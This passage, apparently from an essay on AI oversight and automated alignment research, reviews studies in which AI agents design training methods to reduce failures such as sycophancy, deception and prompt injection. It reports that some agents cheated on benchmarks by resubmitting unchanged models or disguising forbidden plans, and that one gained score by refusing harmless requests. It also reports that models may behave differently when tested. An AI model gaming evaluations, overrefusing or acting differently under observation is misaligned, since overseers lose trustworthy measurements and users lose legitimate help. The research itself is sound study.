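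Planted faults offer a more direct check. If an evaluator finds 40 of 50 planted faults, its detection rate is 80 per cent, so finding 120 natural faults would suggest a total of about 150. This estimate will be too low if natural faults are harder to find than planted ones. For this kind of research, Anthropic released a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to exploit biases in reward models and to conceal that it does so. Automated red-teaming did not reveal this objective, so the model is a harder test than an obvious planted fault.

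Some runs give only a limit or a range for the burden, which statisticians call censored data. If a model misses its target after 4,096 examples, researchers know only that it needs more. If it misses at one check and passes at the next, the burden lies between the two. Dropping the runs that never reach the target would remove the models that are hardest to correct, so the protocol uses a regression that accepts limits and ranges as data.

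Finally, researchers should register their rule for reaching a verdict before they see the results. With the margin of 0.1 that Canale used and a threshold of 1, scaling helps if the whole interval for α lies below 0.9, and there is alignment debt if the whole interval lies above 1.1. If the interval lies entirely between those values, correction keeps pace. Any other result is undetermined. Under the full protocol, a verdict counts only if it holds for two measures of burden and both kinds of evaluator.

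Neither of Canale's main studies met all of these conditions:

| Requirement | Spam reanalysis | Qwen2.5 pilot |
|---|---|---|
| One recipe at every size | No | Yes |
| Training separate from testing | Same attack in both | Different questions, same format |
| Two measures of burden | No | No |
| Evaluator that grows with the model | No | No |
| Measured detection rate | No | No |
| Runs per size | 2 | 3, but 1 at 72 billion and 1 for the backdoor |
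| Registered verdict rule | Yes | Yes |

Estimating the exponent precisely will also take more data. In the spam reanalysis, measured burdens typically differed from the fitted line by a factor of about 1.8. With that much scatter, measuring five model sizes spanning a factor of 100 would give an interval of about ±0.5 around the exponent. Narrowing the interval to ±0.1 would require measurements that typically fall within about 11 per cent of the line.

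Even a precise study would be open to other distortions. Many safety scores rise with general capability, so the protocol calls for reporting each trend with and without a correction for capability. Test questions are more likely to have leaked into the training data of models trained on more text. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this recognition follows a regular trend with model size. If larger models recognise tests more often, the measured burden could fall while the real one does not. Canale did not check for leaked questions or test recognition.

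### Several protocols at several budgets

This protocol varies the size of the corrected model and keeps the method fixed, so it can't separate the effect of compute from that of the method's structure. To separate them, researchers would have to run several oversight methods on the same models, each with several compute budgets. For example, they could compare a single judge, repeated votes and debate, or compare a red-teamer that makes independent attempts with one that revises its earlier attempts.

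Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that error grows with the overseen model's size N as N^h and falls with oversight compute C as C^(−b). Holding the error steady then takes compute proportional to N^(h/b), so the burden exponent α is h/b. If a method's structure only reduces the error by a constant factor, it saves the same proportion of compute at every model size and leaves α unchanged. Doubling b or halving h would halve α. A study of one method can estimate its α, but only a comparison of methods can show whether their structure changes the constant factor, the return on compute (b) or the difficulty of overseeing larger models (h).

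Comparing three methods across five model sizes and four budgets, with three repetitions each, would take 180 runs. Canale's whole project, with about 100 runs in its main studies, cost around $360 in computing, so a comparison using small adapters looks affordable. Training debaters or red-teamers by reinforcement learning at every size would cost far more.

The researchers would also have to decide whether to keep each method's settings, such as a critic's word limit, the same for all model sizes. If they adjusted the settings for each model, the exponent would include the benefit of that tuning, and they would need to record the hours spent on it as well as the compute.

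## AI systems that design oversight methods themselves

If AI agents could adjust an oversight method to suit each new model, the hours people spend on tuning would matter less. Agents might also invent new methods. Developers could then use compute to produce structure, which would weaken the contrast between compute and structure.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an early attempt in which agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Their score was based on how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's performance and what the strong model would reach if trained on correct answers. *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* (Jengar, 2026) reports that nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 closed 97 per cent of the gap in five days for $18,000. Human researchers closed 23 per cent in seven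 days.

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported a broader test in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Their AI agents designed training methods rather than judges or red-teamers, but the experiment shows in detail how far the agents' search can replace human design.

### Ten failures and a score

For each failure, four agents first surveyed the research literature. Five more agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the survey and the other agents' results, proposed a training method and wrote the code. If a monitoring model approved the code, the agent trained a small target model (2 to 7 billion parameters) for about half an hour on one GPU. A separate program scored the result and added it to a shared leaderboard. The rules banned benchmark data and any training data written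 by Claude or a larger model.

Chen and colleagues also kept one test for each failure hidden from the agents:

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Hidden test |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's stated belief | False assumptions, over several turns |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a disguised harmful request | A new family of jailbreaks |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions planted in data | An agent using tools |
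| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage | New games of the same kind |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false | New incentives to deceive |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | Checking summaries |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | Scenes with two people |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or misuses personal information | A different privacy law |
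| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for what the user wants | Text adventures |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently without knowing | Science questions |

On each visible benchmark, a method's score was the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed:

(trained score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

Raising a result from 0.5 to 0.8 closes 60 per cent of the gap to 1. The agents had three to five benchmarks for each failure and tried to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each benchmark. They had to improve results on every benchmark, because a method that closed 90 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would have a geometric mean of zero, although its ordinary average would be 60 per cent.

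Anthropic reports that the best methods closed 26 to 96 per cent of the gap. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on the hidden test, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

### What the agents designed

To find out which part of a method mattered most, Chen and colleagues restricted what the agents could change in separate runs on sycophancy:

| What the agents could change | Best share of the gap closed |
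|---|---|
| Choice of public training data | 6.0% |
| Any training data, including new data | 4.5% |
| Any training data, plus one extra training objective | 18.7% |
| Any part of the method | 26.4% |

In the first two runs, the model could only learn by imitating example answers. The third run's extra objective trained the model to match the output probabilities of a frozen copy of itself. The best unrestricted method adjusted the copy's internal activations to make it less sycophantic, then trained the model to match the adjusted copy. The agents in the second run tried the most methods but still finished last, so more search did not make up for a poor training objective. Each row comes from a single run, but the difference between the first two rows and the last is large.

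So the agents found useful structure by themselves, though they built it from published techniques. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods were versions of one published approach. On deception, the best agent and the best human researcher both trained the model to give the same answer with and without pressure. The agent also added pairs of examples that differed only in whether a planted statement was true, so that the model wouldn't learn to contradict whatever it read.

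### Gains over time

Chen and colleagues plotted the best score so far against time. This curve can never fall, and it tends to rise through luck alone as noisy attempts accumulate. On average over the ten failures, the agents reached about 80 per cent of their final score in the first quarter of a run. Chen and colleagues did not vary the number of agents systematically or compare agents trained with different amounts of compute, so their results do not establish a scaling law for automated research.

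Two longer runs used twelve agents, each with eight GPUs, for a week to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once in models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. The score came from Petri, a tool in which one model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and a judge rates the responses. A score of 20 could mean closing about a fifth of the gap on all ten behaviours.

| Time | 32-billion model | 72-billion model |
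|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 11.2 | 4.2 |
| 1 day | 17.1 | 20.2 |
| 3 days | 18.3 | 38.7 |
| 7 days | 21.6 | 38.7 |

With the larger model, the last 80 hours and 112 submissions produced nothing better.

Higher benchmark scores also stopped bringing much improvement on a separate test. Chen and colleagues used Petri to test four methods from different parts of the leaderboard for deception, on a scale where 10 is worst. The untrained model scored 7.5, a method near the middle of the leaderboard scored 5.4, and the winner scored 5.7. For prompt injection, the scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. The methods may have gained all they can from the benchmarks, or the small models may be close to their limit. Returns could also be falling gradually instead of stopping, but four methods per failure are too few to tell.

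### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people with an average of 2.5 years of experience in AI safety, each of whom had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures and had up to eight hours for each. The research team then implemented the ideas and scored them the same way as the agents' methods. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and took an average of 6.4 hours to do so.

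Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the human participants never saw a result and couldn't revise their ideas. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scored methods, so it includes some luck. The participants may not represent the strongest researchers either, since those at leading laboratories might have more time and resources to develop an idea.

The size of the agents' lead depends on which human result they are compared with. On deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on average over several runs, while the six human ideas averaged 20 per cent. But Anthropic also says Claude's best method performed only 20 per cent better than the best human proposal.

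The costs differed less than the numbers of attempts did. Agents cost about $4 an hour and people $150, so five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, while one human idea cost up to $1,200. These figures exclude GPU time. A fairer test would let people spend the same total budget on several rounds of experiments.

Agents did about as well in 30 runs that started from a human idea as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction. When five agents working on jailbreaks each started from a different human idea, they soon converged on similar methods.

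### What people still supplied

People chose the failures and the benchmarks, and inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses before accepting each benchmark. They also picked target models with plenty of room to improve.

Scoring agents on several benchmarks proved essential. When Chen and colleagues used only one prompt-injection benchmark, the best method closed 70.9 per cent of the gap on that benchmark, but widened it by 11.9 per cent on a second and closed only 2.0 per cent on a third. They then repeated the test on jailbreaks with three teams, each scored on a different benchmark. The teams trained and scored 453 methods, and the best ones brought almost no average improvement on benchmarks the teams hadn't optimised for.

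Rules against side effects mattered just as much. In the week-long run on the 32-billion-parameter model, one submission scored 48.0, more than twice the winner's 21.6, but it was disqualified because it achieved that score partly by refusing harmless requests.

The main experiment had a weaker check on general capabilities, which usually rejected a method only if a test score fell by more than about 11 to 13 points. All ten winning methods made the target model worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points.

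Chen and colleagues also checked for cheating and found it in 39 of 1,601 proposals. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. In other cases, agents imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan. None of these attempts became a reported method. However, Claude Opus 4.8 both powered the agents and confirmed suspected cheating, so it could have missed tricks that the agents also failed to recognise as cheating. Chen and colleagues warn that agents more intent on a high score could tamper with the evaluation itself.

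People therefore moved from designing methods to designing the contest, as they had with GPT-Red. This fits Sutton's preference for search over built-in knowledge, provided that someone can supply a score worth optimizing.

### Research without a trusted score

Chen and colleagues limit their claim to failures that people can already measure. The version on Anthropic's blog had a broader title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The title of the later version dropped "reliably" and added "well-characterized".

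*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that much alignment research has no clear standard of success and that human judgement of it is systematically flawed. For example, researchers have to decide what a good test result implies about situations too dangerous to test, and how to combine evidence from tests that may share a blind spot, as the judges on a panel can. A safety assessment could therefore be badly wrong even if every test result in it was reported correctly.

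Agents could make this problem worse without intending to deceive anyone. If developers train them to produce research that people approve of, the remaining errors will tend to be those reviewers are least likely to notice. This is over-optimisation again, with human approval as the proxy. More compute could then make a safety assessment more convincing without making it more accurate. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could happen, but they do not measure how often it would.

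In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research that no program could score. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect a change in the kind of data a model is given. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional money for GPUs. The papers' authors then reviewed the results and scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

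The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments and repairs to faulty GPU set-ups. The reviewers found their first hypotheses reasonable. But the agents abandoned their most ambitious ideas after small, weak experiments. On the personas question, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five hours. AI reviewers repeatedly criticised the drafts, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of rethinking the research. Both runs ended with more than half of the $3,000 budget unspent, so more money probably wouldn't have helped.

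Chen and colleagues' agents used the same model but had a leaderboard that showed which approaches to keep. AI reviewers might eventually provide a similar signal for open-ended research, since they raised many of the same criticisms as the human experts. However, Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether these reviewers recognise good work, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

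Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. When the researchers repeated one question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, the agent used up its budget in just over two days, but again ran weak experiments and made no original contribution.

### Whether to leave alignment to AI researchers

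In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2026) says alignment needs ways to turn more compute into better intent-following, honesty, monitoring and multi-agent alignment, rather than one clever idea. Finding them will take repeated experiments, which AI can help with. He thinks more capable models are becoming better aligned, but not quickly enough to match the higher stakes of their use. He rejects the view that models are already aligned well enough to take over alignment research, and adds that developers can't wait for AI to do this work because they are already deploying models in riskier settings.

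Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic, is more optimistic about delegation. In *Alignment is not solved*, he recalls that early models trained heavily by reinforcement learning lied or cheated on tests, but he thinks the problem increasingly looks solvable. He hopes developers can align a model somewhat short of superintelligence well enough to trust it, then have many copies do thousands of researcher-years of alignment work within months. He thinks present efforts are still needed, and Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes him as warning that the problem can be solvable without yet being solved.

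Chen and colleagues tried a small version of this plan, in which a weaker model helped to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, it tested more than 50 solutions, and the best closed 65 per cent of the safety gap with about 2,400 examples. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72 per cent. But Sonnet 5 had optimised its data against the same kind of audit that produced these scores, and the audit covered only ten failures. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether the two versions were equally well aligned overall.

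Barak's caution fits the present evidence better. The AI researchers in Leike's plan would have to find failures that nobody has measured and judge their own evidence, and agents did poorly at similar work in Kirgis and colleagues' study. Leike's plan depends on models more capable than Opus 4.8, so the study doesn't refute it. Kirgis and colleagues intend to repeat their test with newer models and more papers.
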